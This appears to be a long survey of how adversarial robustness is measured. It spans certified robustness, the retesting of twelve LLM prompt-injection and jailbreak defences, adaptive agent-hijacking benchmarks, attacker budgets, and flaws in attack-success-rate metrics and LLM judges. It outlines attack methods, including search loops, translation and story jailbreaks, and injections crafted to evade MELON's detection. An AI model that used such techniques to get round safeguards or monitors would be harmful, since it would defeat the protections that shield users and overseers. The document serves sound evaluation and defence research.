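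Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, regard it as hopeless to seek a guarantee for every possible input rather than for a list of test images, and conclude that efforts to certify robustness are "necessarily futile". One of their example classifiers sorts numbers into two groups. It gets all five training points right, but its boundary is at about 0.695, so lowering the point 0.7 by 0.006 changes the answer.

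No classifier that gives more than one answer can withstand alterations of a fixed size at every possible input. If a picture it labels "cat" is turned gradually into one it labels "dog", in steps smaller than the permitted alteration, the label has to switch at some step. The classifier isn't robust at that point, because a permitted alteration changes its answer.

This argument rules out having the same radius at every input, but it doesn't refute smoothing. Izza and Marques-Silva take their definition of certified robustness from Cohen and colleagues, who require only that the answer be constant within "some set" around each input, and that set can be smaller for some inputs than for others. Smoothing gives a small radius near a decision boundary and abstains if the vote is too close.

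The 49% certified accuracy on ImageNet was measured on 500 photographs, so as an estimate for similar photographs it has a sampling error of about ±4 percentage points. It doesn't certify any particular new photograph. To certify one that a user submits, the product has to run the whole procedure on it, which takes 100,000 runs of the network.

### Rerunning old certification code

A proof is weak evidence if other laboratories can't check it, and certification code quickly becomes outdated. In *Confronting the Reproducibility Crisis*, Moulton, McCully and Hastings (2024) tried to reproduce the results of a survey of certified robustness using the survey's own toolkit, VeriGauge.

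Some of the required software was no longer available from the usual sources, and the toolkit needed a version of Python that current operating systems no longer included. The toolkit couldn't use the team's modern graphics card, so they found an older computer with the same model of card as the original study. The tests then ran out of memory. After the team set aside 64 GB of disk space as extra memory, one test tried to use 18.5 GB on a graphics card that had 8 GB. In the end, 16 of the original tests "more or less successfully ran".

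Moulton and colleagues compared five reproduced accuracy figures for networks that read handwritten digits with the originals. Three were within one percentage point. The other two fell from 83.27% to 78% and from 35.87% to 28%, and they take these drops as a sign of poor reproducibility.

That conclusion may be too strong. All five new figures are whole percentages, which suggests that the team tested 100 images. With so few, the margin of error on a figure near 36% is about ±9 points, so chance could explain even the largest gap. The original figures also come from a table of accuracy on unaltered images, so the comparison doesn't show that any proof was wrong. The difficulty of getting the code to run at all supports the team's case better than these figures do.

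Moulton and colleagues recommend software containers, which package a program with everything it needs to run. They also call for archives of old software versions, fuller instructions and standard test procedures. VNN-COMP already does much of this. It requires standard file formats and automatic installation scripts, and in 2026 the organisers released their evaluation platform, which runs each tool in a container. But several leading tools depend on commercial software, so an archived copy may stop working when a licence expires. Written-out proofs would remain checkable for longer, because a future laboratory could write a new checker without getting the original verifier to run again.

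### Guarantees for language models

Researchers have extended these methods to text, but mostly for small classifiers and narrowly defined changes. Ladner and colleagues cite earlier proofs that cover replaced words, replaced symbols and deleted text. Their contest also includes the safeNLP benchmark, which has two networks that each sort sentences into two classes. One detects users asking whether they are talking to a robot, and the other deals with medical questions.

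safeNLP starts with a sentence and generates variants with the same meaning, for example by changing letters, swapping words or having a language model rephrase it. A language model then converts each variant into a point with 30 coordinates. safeNLP draws the smallest box that contains all these points, and a verifier tries to prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere inside it. The two best tools settled all 1,080 cases, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples.

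Those proofs cover only the small classifier, which has 128 neurons in its hidden layer, and not the language model that produces the numbers. A new paraphrase could land outside the box, where there is no guarantee. A counterexample may also be harmless, because some points in the box may not correspond to any real sentence.

*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) applies smoothing to a language model that detects network intrusions. It adds noise to numerical measurements of the traffic, so the certificate covers changes to those measurements but not to the wording of a prompt. Under the study's attacks, the system was up to 30 percentage points more robust than its certificates guaranteed. The researchers attribute this gap to cautious bounds based on only 200 samples. The attacks may also have been too weak to show the system's true robustness,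 because they were designed against a different model and then transferred.

Neither guarantee covers jailbreaks of a chatbot. Smoothing needs a fixed set of labels to vote on and a measure of distance between inputs, and a chatbot that writes free text has neither. A filter that only accepts or rejects a prompt is easier to certify, and safeNLP suggests using verified classifiers in this way. But the proof would still apply only to a chosen set of alterations to the prompt. For example, a pupil could ask for the homework answer as a scene in a play, and that rewritten request could easily fall outside the certified box.

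## Twelve language-model defences retested in 2025

No one has proved that a chatbot resists jailbreaks, so developers who claim that theirs does have to cite attacks that failed. By 2025 many were testing with collections of old attack prompts, or with a general-purpose attack program given little computation. Nasr and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, instead tailored their attacks to each defence and fully or substantially broke all twelve.

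### What the defences do

RPO and Circuit Breakers target jailbreaks, and the other ten target prompt injection. The twelve take four approaches:

- Spotlighting, prompt sandwiching and RPO change the prompt. Spotlighting marks the text the model should trust, sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material, and RPO adds wording that a program has tuned to block harmful requests.
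- Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks.
- Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are separate classifiers that screen what goes into or comes out of the model.
- Data Sentinel and MELON rely on a secret. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the incoming text, and flags the text if the model fails. MELON runs an agent twice, swapping the user's request for a dummy one the second time. If the agent takes the same action anyway, the instruction presumably came from the material it read.

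### How the attackers searched

Every attack followed the same loop. The attacker proposes some texts, scores how close each came to the goal, keeps the most promising and uses them to write the next batch. Nasr and colleagues ran this loop in four ways:

- The gradient attack uses the model's parameters to choose which words to swap. It is much less reliable on text than on images, because a word can't change by a tiny amount. The standard recipe takes 256,000 queries to write a suffix of 20 tokens (words or parts of words). They used it only against RPO.
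- In reinforcement learning, an attacking model practises on the defended system, and training strengthens whatever scored well. The attacker got five tries per session and 32 sessions per case, and had the methods section of the paper that proposed the defence.
- The evolutionary search has a language model write variations on earlier attempts, while another model marks the results from 1 to 10. It stopped after 800 queries.
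- More than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes across 40 challenges. They could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, but nobody told them which defence was in place, if any.

The attacks also had different levels of access. The gradient attack was white-box, the reinforcement-learning attack used the probabilities that the model assigned to the attacker's target text, and the evolutionary search used the filters' confidence scores. An outsider attacking a commercial product would usually have less access.

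*PIPETTE* (2026), which proposes a way to train agents against prompt injection, notes that "adaptive" has two meanings. Machine-learning researchers use it for an attacker who knows the defence, while security researchers use it for one who learns from repeated attempts. Nasr and colleagues' tests of MELON show how much knowing the defence can help. On one model, the evolutionary search reached a 76% success rate by trial and error alone. With full knowledge of MELON's design, it reached 95% because it quickly found injections that took effect only in the first of MELON's two runs.

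### Old and new success rates

Nasr and colleagues tested eight of the twelve defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark from ETH Zurich in which an agent works with simulated email, travel booking, banking and office chat. Each scenario pairs a user's task with an attacker's. In an example from the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *AgentDojo* page, the user wants the agent to summarise an article and send it to Alice, and the attacker wants it to send Alice a link.

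Each cell below gives the success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attack, then that of the evolutionary search. MetaSecAlign has its own column because it is a model, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained further to resist injection.

| Added defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | MetaSecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% → 100% | 0% → 75% | 5% → 96% |
| Spotlighting | 28% → 99% | 0% → 47% | 1% → 99% |
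| Prompt sandwiching | 21% → 95% | 0% → 69% | 4% → 99% |
| Protect AI | 15% → 90% | 0% → 81% | 6% → 94% |
| PIGuard | 0% → 71% | 0% → 49% | 0% → 64% |
| PromptGuard | 26% → 94% | 0% → 75% | 4% → 95% |
| Model Armor | 28% → 90% | 0% → 56% | 4% → 82% |
| MELON | 0% → 89% | 0% → 71% | 0% → 84% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no added defence. A developer who tested a useless filter on that model could therefore have reported perfect security.

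Nasr and colleagues report that attack success against the two prompting defences, Spotlighting and sandwiching, rose from as low as 1% to above 95%. That is roughly right for three of the four models they used, but on GPT-5 Mini the search reached only 47% and 69%. Spotlighting seems to have helped there, at least against an attacker with 800 queries. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini as well, but they didn't test this.

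The other four defences did no better. The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded every time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ, and 98% of the time against RPO, where the gradient attack succeeded 96% of the time. Data Sentinel's developers had reported that it missed almost no attacks, but the reinforcement-learning attack evaded it every time and made the model do the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

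People did better still. On the 29 scenarios that both the contest and the evolutionary search covered, the participants between them beat every scenario, while the search beat 69%. The comparison isn't quite fair, since it sets hundreds of people against a single run of a program. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them beat 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

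### Why the rates don't rank the defences

Nasr and colleagues followed each original paper's test procedure, so the twelve results come from four benchmarks and from different attacks. They therefore warn against reading the table as a ranking with PIGuard at the top.

Ranking the defences would mislead even within AgentDojo, where the scenarios and the search were the same, because the search's results vary a lot from run to run and each scenario got only one run. A filter can also score well by blocking too much. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of ordinary tasks without a defence but only 39% with PIGuard.

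The contest's success rates are even harder to interpret. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, 28.8% of submissions succeeded without a defence and 43.7% with Spotlighting. Spotlighting probably didn't make the model that much weaker. Participants ranged from experts to people submitting the same text over and over, so the success rate depends heavily on who took part and how long they kept trying.

Nasr and colleagues also checked every successful attack by hand, because an automated attacker optimises its score and will exploit any flaw in the scoring. In the StruQ test, the attacker had to make the model print a particular phrase. When the attacker could also choose the phrase, it learned to repeat a string many times, because language models tend to continue repetition. This produced a high score without measuring how well StruQ worked. The programs that judge whether an answer is harmful are also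 models, so an attack can fool the judge instead of the defence. In the contest, AgentDojo's automatic check sometimes got the result wrong, and human judges had to settle appeals.

### Harder to define and to evaluate

Faulty judges are one of several problems that Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Position*, whose 2026 conference version is subtitled "Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress". They argue that the move from image classifiers to language models made robustness harder to define, achieve and evaluate.

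There is no formal definition of a harmful answer, and people without expert knowledge struggle to tell whether dangerous instructions would work, so testers use another language model as the judge. If the defence is a filter that resembles the judge, it will block the answers the judge would have counted as harmful. It can then score almost perfectly while letting through harmful answers that the judge also fails to detect.

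A chatbot is also supposed to withhold certain answers whatever the prompt, so any prompt is a legitimate attack. There is no limit like 8/255 to ensure that two laboratories search the same space. And companies update their models without notice, so a laboratory that repeats a test may be testing a different system.

Rando and colleagues argue that newer models may be better at resisting the average attack, with little improvement in the worst case. They are responding to the objection that the field has finally moved from toy problems to real ones and that newer models are clearly harder to attack. They want researchers who seek scientific understanding to work on narrow, exactly defined problems, even artificial ones.

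Prompt injection seems easier to score without human judgement than jailbreaks, because success can be a matter of fact, such as whether an email was sent. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) goes further by making the attacker's goal a harmless action unrelated to the user's request. In one scenario, the user is booking a tutoring session, and the attack succeeds if the agent logs a particular set of health readings. A short program compares the agent's action with the target, so nobody has to judge harm. However, an attack that succeeds on this test isn't necessarily dangerous.

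### Agents under repeated attack

The US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had made the case for adaptive tests in January 2025. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes attacks on an agent that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the most resistant models on AgentDojo. The strongest existing attack hijacked the agent in 11% of cases. Red teamers from the US and UK institutes then developed new attacks using some of the user tasks and tested them on held-out tasks, where the best one succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the three AgentDojo environments they were not designed for.

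CAISI also found that, across five attacker tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. If each attempt had independently had a 57% chance of success, 25 attempts would have succeeded almost every time, so the failures must have clustered in cases that were hard to hijack even with repeated attempts. CAISI recommends reporting each task separately, partly for this reason and partly because the tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom.

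The gap between one attempt and many is easier to see in newer models. *Adaptive Adversaries*, a 2026 benchmark by Devina Jain, David Hartmann and Chuan Li, has 21 scenarios in which one language model attacks another for up to 15 rounds. Only the attacker has a memory of earlier rounds.

| Defender | Attack success in round 1 | Within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 9.5% |
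| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

The rates were still rising at round 15, when the researchers stopped to save computing power. The rates also depend on the scoring. The *Adaptive Adversaries* conference abstract gives 8.3% to 19.0% for what seem to be the same 945 contests, so the team probably changed a scoring rule between versions.

Jain, Hartmann and Li tested on three scenarios whether the later rounds succeeded because the attacker learned or just because it had more tries. With the same 15 attempts each, an attacker that could see its earlier attempts won 13 of 36 contests, and one that couldn't won none of 36. But *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports the opposite for jailbreaks, where ten adaptive turns did worse than ten independent repeats of the first turn.

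The two results may be compatible. In the Gemini study, a single turn succeeded about 20% of the time. At that rate, at least one of ten independent tries would succeed 89% of the time, so learning from earlier tries could add little. When a first try almost never works, as in the table, repeated tries without learning aren't enough.

The researchers also tested how well fixed attacks carry over to other models by replaying attacks saved from 62 successful contests in the benchmark. The attacks worked 67.2% of the time on the model they had originally beaten and 11.8% of the time on the other two. A fixed attack set built on one model would therefore make a different model look much safer than it is.

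Testing only with prewritten attacks can also rank models in the wrong order. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven web-browsing agents. Prewritten injections succeeded 2.05% of the time against Claude Sonnet 5 and 0.59% against Kimi K2, so Kimi looked safer. After up to 64 adaptive attempts, the success rates were 30.66% against Sonnet and 95.41% against Kimi.

### How much should the attacker be allowed to spend?

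All these rates depend on the attacker's budget, such as the number of attempts allowed, so a tester could honestly report very different rates for the same system. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's success rates for adaptive attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent: 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

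Nasr and colleagues assume the attacker has a lot of computing power, which they note is standard in security research. They make this assumption because they want to know whether a defence works, rather than how hard it is to break. They accept that a defence may rely on being computationally hard to break, as ciphers do. But breaking a good cipher takes more computation than current technology can deliver, while a defence that a cluster of processors can break in a day only inconveniences the attacker.

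Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, answer that real attackers have finite budgets and choose attacks that are worth the effort. They borrow the work factor, the effort needed to break a system, from classical security and say that a defender should aim to make attacks take too much effort instead of aiming for perfect robustness. In their example, one model complies with a harmful request at once and another only on the tenth attempt, but a test that allows ten attempts scores both as broken. Apruzzese similarly said in a 2023 talk that any attack will succeed given enough resources, so a defence exists to "raise the bar".

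*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) gives two practical reasons to limit an attacker's queries. Queries cost money, and a long run of suspicious ones may get the attacker noticed. The paper compares attacks using the same number of queries for each.

The critics are right that the effort an attack takes matters, but most of the twelve defences barely increased it. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro with no defence, the evolutionary search needed a median of 13 queries to find its first success. Spotlighting and sandwiching each raised the median to 14, too small an increase to deter an attacker, while PIGuard raised it to 46. These medians cover only the scenarios where the search succeeded, so they understate the effort needed in the hard ones.

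The assumption that attackers have ample computing power matters more when a system survives a modest attack. As with image classifiers, the developer can then fairly claim robustness against a weaker attacker, provided the claim states the attacker's limit, such as 150 queries.

### Defences that have withstood adaptive attacks

*RAISED* (2026) proposes another way of training models against injection. The researchers tried an adaptive attack program, but its score stayed at zero for most of the systems they tested. They wrote that "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness" and claimed robustness only against fixed attacks.

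Gemini 4 Argon probably has the strongest result for a model without outside protection. Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested it in November 2026 with a team of 16 AI agents that share notes and try up to 320 injections per scenario. Agents running on three weaker Gemini models succeeded in at most 1% of scenarios within 150 queries, while agents running on Gemini 4 Argon itself succeeded in 13%, and in 34% with the full budget. A laboratory that had only the weaker models to attack with could have wrongly concluded that prompt injection was solved.

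Tests by human attackers might also have made the defences look safer than they were. Kurakin and colleagues report that attacks from a large public contest now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models, so people may be losing the advantage they had over attack programs in 2025.

Other laboratories will struggle to repeat such tests because researchers, fearing misuse, rarely release their adaptive attackers. Kurakin and colleagues found only one that others could rerun. On AgentDojo, that attacker succeeded in 2 of 80 scenarios against an older Gemini model, while a version of their own attacker succeeded in 6 with just 25 queries per scenario.

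Defences outside the model have a better record so far. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attacking agent that tried to extract secrets from models under nine defence set-ups. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked. The one that leaked nothing, in 15,000 attacks, used ordinary program code to check each reply before delivery. The attacks weren't a random sample, so this result can't establish with 95% confidence that the true leak rate is below 0.02%, as it otherwise would, and a different attacker might find a way through. Checking replies for known secrets is also a much narrower task than stopping every harmful action.

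Progent uses program code to block any action its rules don't permit. Narisetty and colleagues, who work at a company building similar products, tested it with a small open model. The usual fixed attack succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. Their own adaptive attack against Progent succeeded only 2.6% of the time.

That last figure is more worrying than reassuring, because a stronger attack that does worse than a weaker one is a warning sign, as it is in tests of image classifiers. Narisetty and colleagues, who call the result preliminary, suspect that disguising the request to get past Progent also made the agent less likely to obey it. Under attack, the agent completed 27% of its ordinary tasks with Progent, down from 45% without it.

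CaMeL has the strongest case because it doesn't depend on recognising attacks. It fixes the agent's plan from the user's request before the agent reads any untrusted material, so text in a web page can't add a step. Nasr and colleagues left out such defences because their attack was certain to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. According to figures that Narisetty and colleagues quote, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no injection within its threat model succeeded.

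That threat model leaves out some real attacks. An injection could still make the agent write a misleading summary, and CaMeL's designers demonstrated two ways of leaking information indirectly. Some useful tasks also require the agent to act on what it reads. If a user asks an agent to read an email and add any meeting requests to the calendar, the sender has to be able to influence what the agent does. CaMeL handles such cases by asking the user to approve the action, but an attacker can then try to deceive the user.

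## Two attack success rates that could not be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues show that two attack success rates can be impossible to compare even when they come from the same paper, model and judge.

Their main example comes from *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation* (2023), in which Huang and colleagues proposed a jailbreak that varies the model's settings and leaves the harmful request unchanged. On Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta, they reported an ASR of 0.89 for their method and 0.31 for GCG, a gradient attack that adds a tuned string of characters to the request. They concluded that their method was more effective.

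### One response against 392

A language model generates text partly at random, and settings such as "temperature" control how random it is. Huang and colleagues tried 49 combinations of settings and collected eight responses with each, or 392 per request. A scoring program picked the most promising response, and the judge decided whether it was a success. For GCG, they ran the search for 500 steps and then generated a single response with the final string.

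The 0.89 is therefore close to the share of requests for which at least one of 392 responses succeeds, while the 0.31 is the share for which one particular response does. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is:

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

With *p* at 1%, this gives about 40% for 50 tries and 98% for 392. An attack that rarely works can therefore score higher than GCG did by getting more tries. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer comparison would count GCG as successful if any of 392 strings from its 500 steps worked.

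They also reran the experiment with 49 responses per request at every setting. On the 13B model, about 20% of single responses succeeded at nearly all settings, with changes only at the highest temperatures. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 rose steadily with temperature. The nearly constant single-response rate partly contradicts Huang and colleagues' claim that certain settings make the model more vulnerable, although that rate rose more noticeably on the smaller 7B model.

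An example with 100 requests shows how one rate can rise while the other stays flat. At a low temperature, 20 of them always succeed and 80 never do, so the ASR is 20% however often the attacker tries. At a high temperature, every request succeeds 20% of the time. The ASR for a single try is still 20%, but with 49 tries it is almost 100%.

### Repeating the plain request

If repetition alone raises the ASR so much, a jailbreak tested with many tries should have to beat the plain request repeated as many times. Chu and colleagues (2024) compared 17 jailbreak methods, giving each about 50 tries per request but trying the plain request only once. Chouldechova and colleagues later sent the same 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, at a temperature of 2.0, and got an ASR of 0.83. In the earlier study, the best jailbreak scored 0.88 on that model, and most scored below 0.6.

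They used a different judge from Chu and colleagues, so the 0.83 and the 0.88 are not strictly comparable either. The 0.83 may also be too high. At such a high temperature a model often produces garbled text, and Huang and colleagues had found that their judge, which Chouldechova and colleagues reused, sometimes counted output without any words as a success. If a judge wrongly counts 3.5% of responses as successes, and its errors are independent, 50 tries will produce an ASR of 0.83 on a model that never complies.

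A later experiment shows how much the measured success rate depends on the judge. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent each of 50 plain requests to Llama 2 7B 100 times at a temperature of 0.8, a common default. A judge that only checked for refusal phrases counted at least one success for all 50 requests. A judge that also rated how specific and convincing the answers were counted at least one success for 25. Even the lower figure suggests that a model that refuses a request once may comply if asked again.

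The formula for repeated tries is itself a simplification, because some requests are much harder to get answered than others. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, let the chance of success vary from request to request, following a beta distribution. They use the results of *n* tries to predict the ASR after a larger number *N*:

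$$1-\mathrm{ASR}_N\approx(1-\mathrm{ASR}_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{a}$$

The exponent *a* describes how quickly the share of requests on which the attack has not yet succeeded falls with more tries. The tester estimates it from the first *n* tries. Suppose an attack succeeds on 60% of requests within 100 tries and *a* is 0.4. The predicted success rate within 1,000 tries is 84%. If every request had the same chance of success per try, it would be 99.99%.

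Feng and colleagues used this method to predict the ASR at 1,000 tries from 100 tries, and were off by less than two percentage points on average, compared with 12 for a simpler method. They also found two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini where the one that did worse on the first try was ahead by the fifteenth. A ranking of attacks may therefore hold only for one number of tries, and testers would do better to report the ASR at several.

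### What an ASR estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues compare an ASR to a survival rate in a medical trial. If a new treatment's two-year survival rate is higher than the old treatment's three-year rate, that doesn't show the new treatment is better, because the two rates estimate different quantities. Enrolling more patients wouldn't make them comparable.

To say which quantity an ASR estimates, they define a threat model with three components:

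- The success criteria are an exact rule for which responses count as successes. The judge is only an approximation of this rule.
- The distribution of goals is the population of harmful requests that the test requests are supposed to represent.
- The conditions cover everything else that affects the attack, such as the attacker's access and budget and the model's settings.

The tester must also choose how to combine the results. Suppose a laboratory tries three jailbreak templates on ten requests. Template A works on requests 1 to 4, B on requests 3 to 7, and C on requests 8 and 9.

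| How the laboratory combines the results | ASR |
|---|---|
| Successful attempts out of all 30 | 37% |
| Requests that the best single template beats | 50% |
| Requests that at least one template beats | 90% |

Papers call all of these an attack success rate. Even the more specific name "Top-1" is ambiguous, since Chu and colleagues use it for the rate in the last row and the developers of the GPTFuzzer jailbreak use it for the one in the middle. Chouldechova and colleagues often could not tell from a paper's text or published code which rate it had calculated.

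They give two conditions that together are enough to make a comparison of ASRs meaningful. Conceptual coherence requires that the two estimands be worth comparing for the claim in question. Measurement validity requires that each ASR be a sound estimate of its estimand. The comparison of 0.89 with 0.31 lacks conceptual coherence, so it would be misleading even with a perfect judge and unlimited requests.

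A comparison between two systems may not be valid even if both are given the same test. If one developer trained its model on the test requests, the test no longer measures the same thing for both.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

A judge can make two kinds of mistake. Its true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it counts as successes, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts. Let α be the share of responses that are real successes. The judge flags TPR · α of all responses correctly. The other 1 − α are failures, and it flags FPR · (1 − α) of all responses by mistake. The expected ASR is the sum:

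$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ASR}]=\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues apply this to two systems that are equally vulnerable, with α at 0.5. The judge is right about 80% of the responses from each, but it makes different mistakes. Their figures imply these counts for 100 responses from each system:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 50 | 50 |
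| Real successes that the judge counts | 38 (TPR 0.76) | 45 (TPR 0.90) |
| Failures that the judge counts as successes | 8 (FPR 0.16) | 15 (FPR 0.30) |
| Measured ASR | 0.46 | 0.60 |

System B looks considerably less safe, though the only difference is in how the judge reads its answers. Reporting the judge's accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem, because it is 80% in both cases. If the tester knows the two error rates, however, the equation can be solved for α:

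$$\alpha=\frac{\mathrm{ASR}-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}$$

For system A this is (0.46 − 0.16)/0.60, and for system B it is (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60. Both equal 0.5.

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapted it to language-model judges. A tester has people label a sample of responses, estimates the judge's error rates from that sample, and includes the uncertainty of those estimates in the final margin of error.

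That uncertainty can be large. Suppose a laboratory runs the judge on 500 responses from system A and has people label 100 real successes and 100 failures. The margin of error would be about ±4 percentage points with a perfect judge, but Lee and colleagues' formula gives about ±12. Running the judge on a million more responses would still leave it at ±9, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the human-labelled sample.

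Labelling is expensive, so a laboratory may want to measure the judge's error rates on one system and reuse them for another. If it applied system A's error rates to system B, it would calculate (0.60 − 0.16)/0.60 and report an ASR of 73%, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected 60%. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case of this with two models answering biology questions. The judges were much better at marking one model's answers than the other's, and a correction with shared error rates indicated with high confidence that the wrong model was more accurate. Fiedler also warns that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is barely better than guessing, because it divides by TPR − FPR, which is then close to zero.

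Judges treat real systems differently. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak study in which a rule-based judge gave an attack success rate of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the figures were 64% and 36%, reversing the order. Unless the two judges used different definitions of success, at least one of them must have been badly wrong about at least one of the models.

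### How reliable judges were in 2026

Nguyen and colleagues tested eight jailbreak methods on three small open models with three judges, and the choice of judge changed which method looked best. One method translates the request into a language with little training data, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic. It came first with an attack success rate of 96.0% when the judge checked only for refusal phrases, and last with 2.7% when the judge rated the content of the answer. The researchers read 50 of the responses from one model and found that 31 neither refused nor helped, but only translated the request back into English.

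The strictest judge varied by attack method. A trained classifier gave the translation method a success rate of 62.7%, far higher than the content judge did, but it gave a method based on nested science-fiction stories 0%, compared with 37.3% from the content judge. Nguyen and colleagues had no human labels for these responses, so they can show that the judges disagree but not which is right.

Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six widely used judges with human labels on two sets of responses. The judge from JailbreakBench, a public jailbreak benchmark, was right about 85.5% of the responses in one set, but only 64.7% of those it flagged were real successes. These percentages imply that it flagged 85 of the 330 responses, of which 55 were real successes and 30 were not, and that it missed another 18 successes. Its ASR would be 26%, close to the true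 rate of 22%, because the missed successes partly offset the false flags. This would not happen on a more robust system, where there would be few real successes to miss and many failures to flag by mistake.

JADES, which breaks each request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each, did best on both sets, but it wrongly flagged 5.8% of the failed attacks as successful in the set that included refusals. If that error rate carried over to a system that no attack had beaten, JADES would report an ASR of about 6%. A developer can't use JADES alone to show that attacks succeed less than 1% of the time.

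Other judges miss too many successful attacks. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which ranks models by what it costs to break them, checked its judge against 600 human-labelled examples. The judge wrongly flagged 2.3% of failed attacks but missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks. It missed 11.4% in cybersecurity and 33% in biology, so a true ASR of 30% in biology would appear as little more than 20%. Comparing the two fields without correcting for these misses would make biology look safer than it is.

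*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected 6,642 human labels and found that four judges did little better than chance. Judges were sometimes wrong even when they agreed almost unanimously. The human labellers saw only responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful, and by the paper's counts 5,205 of these, or 78%, were harmless. These cases are hard by design, since they leave out the plain refusals that any judge would recognise. The result therefore means that a second judge is a poor check on the first, not that judges are right only half the time in ordinary use.

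Hard cases matter most for attacks that make many tries, because one false alarm is enough to count as a success. One attack in the study tries up to 10,000 versions of a request, each with small random changes. In one comparison it had the highest ASR, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's ASR by the share of its flagged responses that were harmful. This adjustment is cruder than the Rogan–Gladen correction because it ignores the jailbreaks the judge missed, which the researchers couldn't count without labelling unflagged responses. They recommend collecting several flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first.

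The human labels also depend on the definition of harm. *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted a response as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would never work. StrongREJECT, a widely used scoring method, scores specific and convincing answers higher. A judge built for one definition will seem inaccurate under the other, so a tester has to define success before measuring the judge's error rates.

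### Test requests that were not harmful

Even with a perfect judge, an ASR would be misleading if the test requests didn't represent the harm in question. Measurement researchers call this a lack of content validity. Chu and colleagues wrote ten requests for each of 16 kinds of content that AI companies' usage policies restrict. Even without a jailbreak, the models they tested complied with 31% to 52% of the requests overall, and with up to 94% in some categories.

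Chouldechova and colleagues therefore read the requests. One in the adult-content category asked for tips on using adult dating apps, which no reasonable reading of the policies would forbid. They then compared all ten requests on political activities with the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. Complying would clearly have broken the policy for one request, was borderline for seven, and was clearly acceptable for two. Many asked only whether the model *could* do something, such as write campaign material. Llama 3 refused the one request that was clearly against the policy.

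Chu and colleagues had reported that jailbreaks succeeded most often in this category, with an ASR above 0.80 on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 despite OpenAI's ban. The check suggests that this figure is weak evidence of how well those models enforced the ban. The check also casts doubt on comparisons between categories, because nobody had made the requests equally difficult. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to giving a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate-level test in another. They accept such a comparison if the requests in each category are a fair sample of what users ask, because the difference in ASR then reflects what happens in use.

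### Small samples and software settings

Test sets are often too small to detect the differences that papers report. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, note that common jailbreak test sets have 100 to 500 requests and that some researchers use as few as 40 of them. If 75 of 150 attacks succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. This interval covers only the uncertainty from which requests were sampled.

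Software choices also affect the ASR. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG against Llama 3.1 8B with several set-ups that a careful researcher might choose, varying how the program formats a conversation, how precisely it stores the model's numbers and which characters the attack may use. The ASR ranged from 71% to 85%. Leaving out the standard opening instructions to the model lowered it to 47%. In a test on Llama 2, failing to account for one invisible space cut the ASR from 91% to 63%. Papers seldom report such details, so another laboratory following the published method could easily get them wrong.

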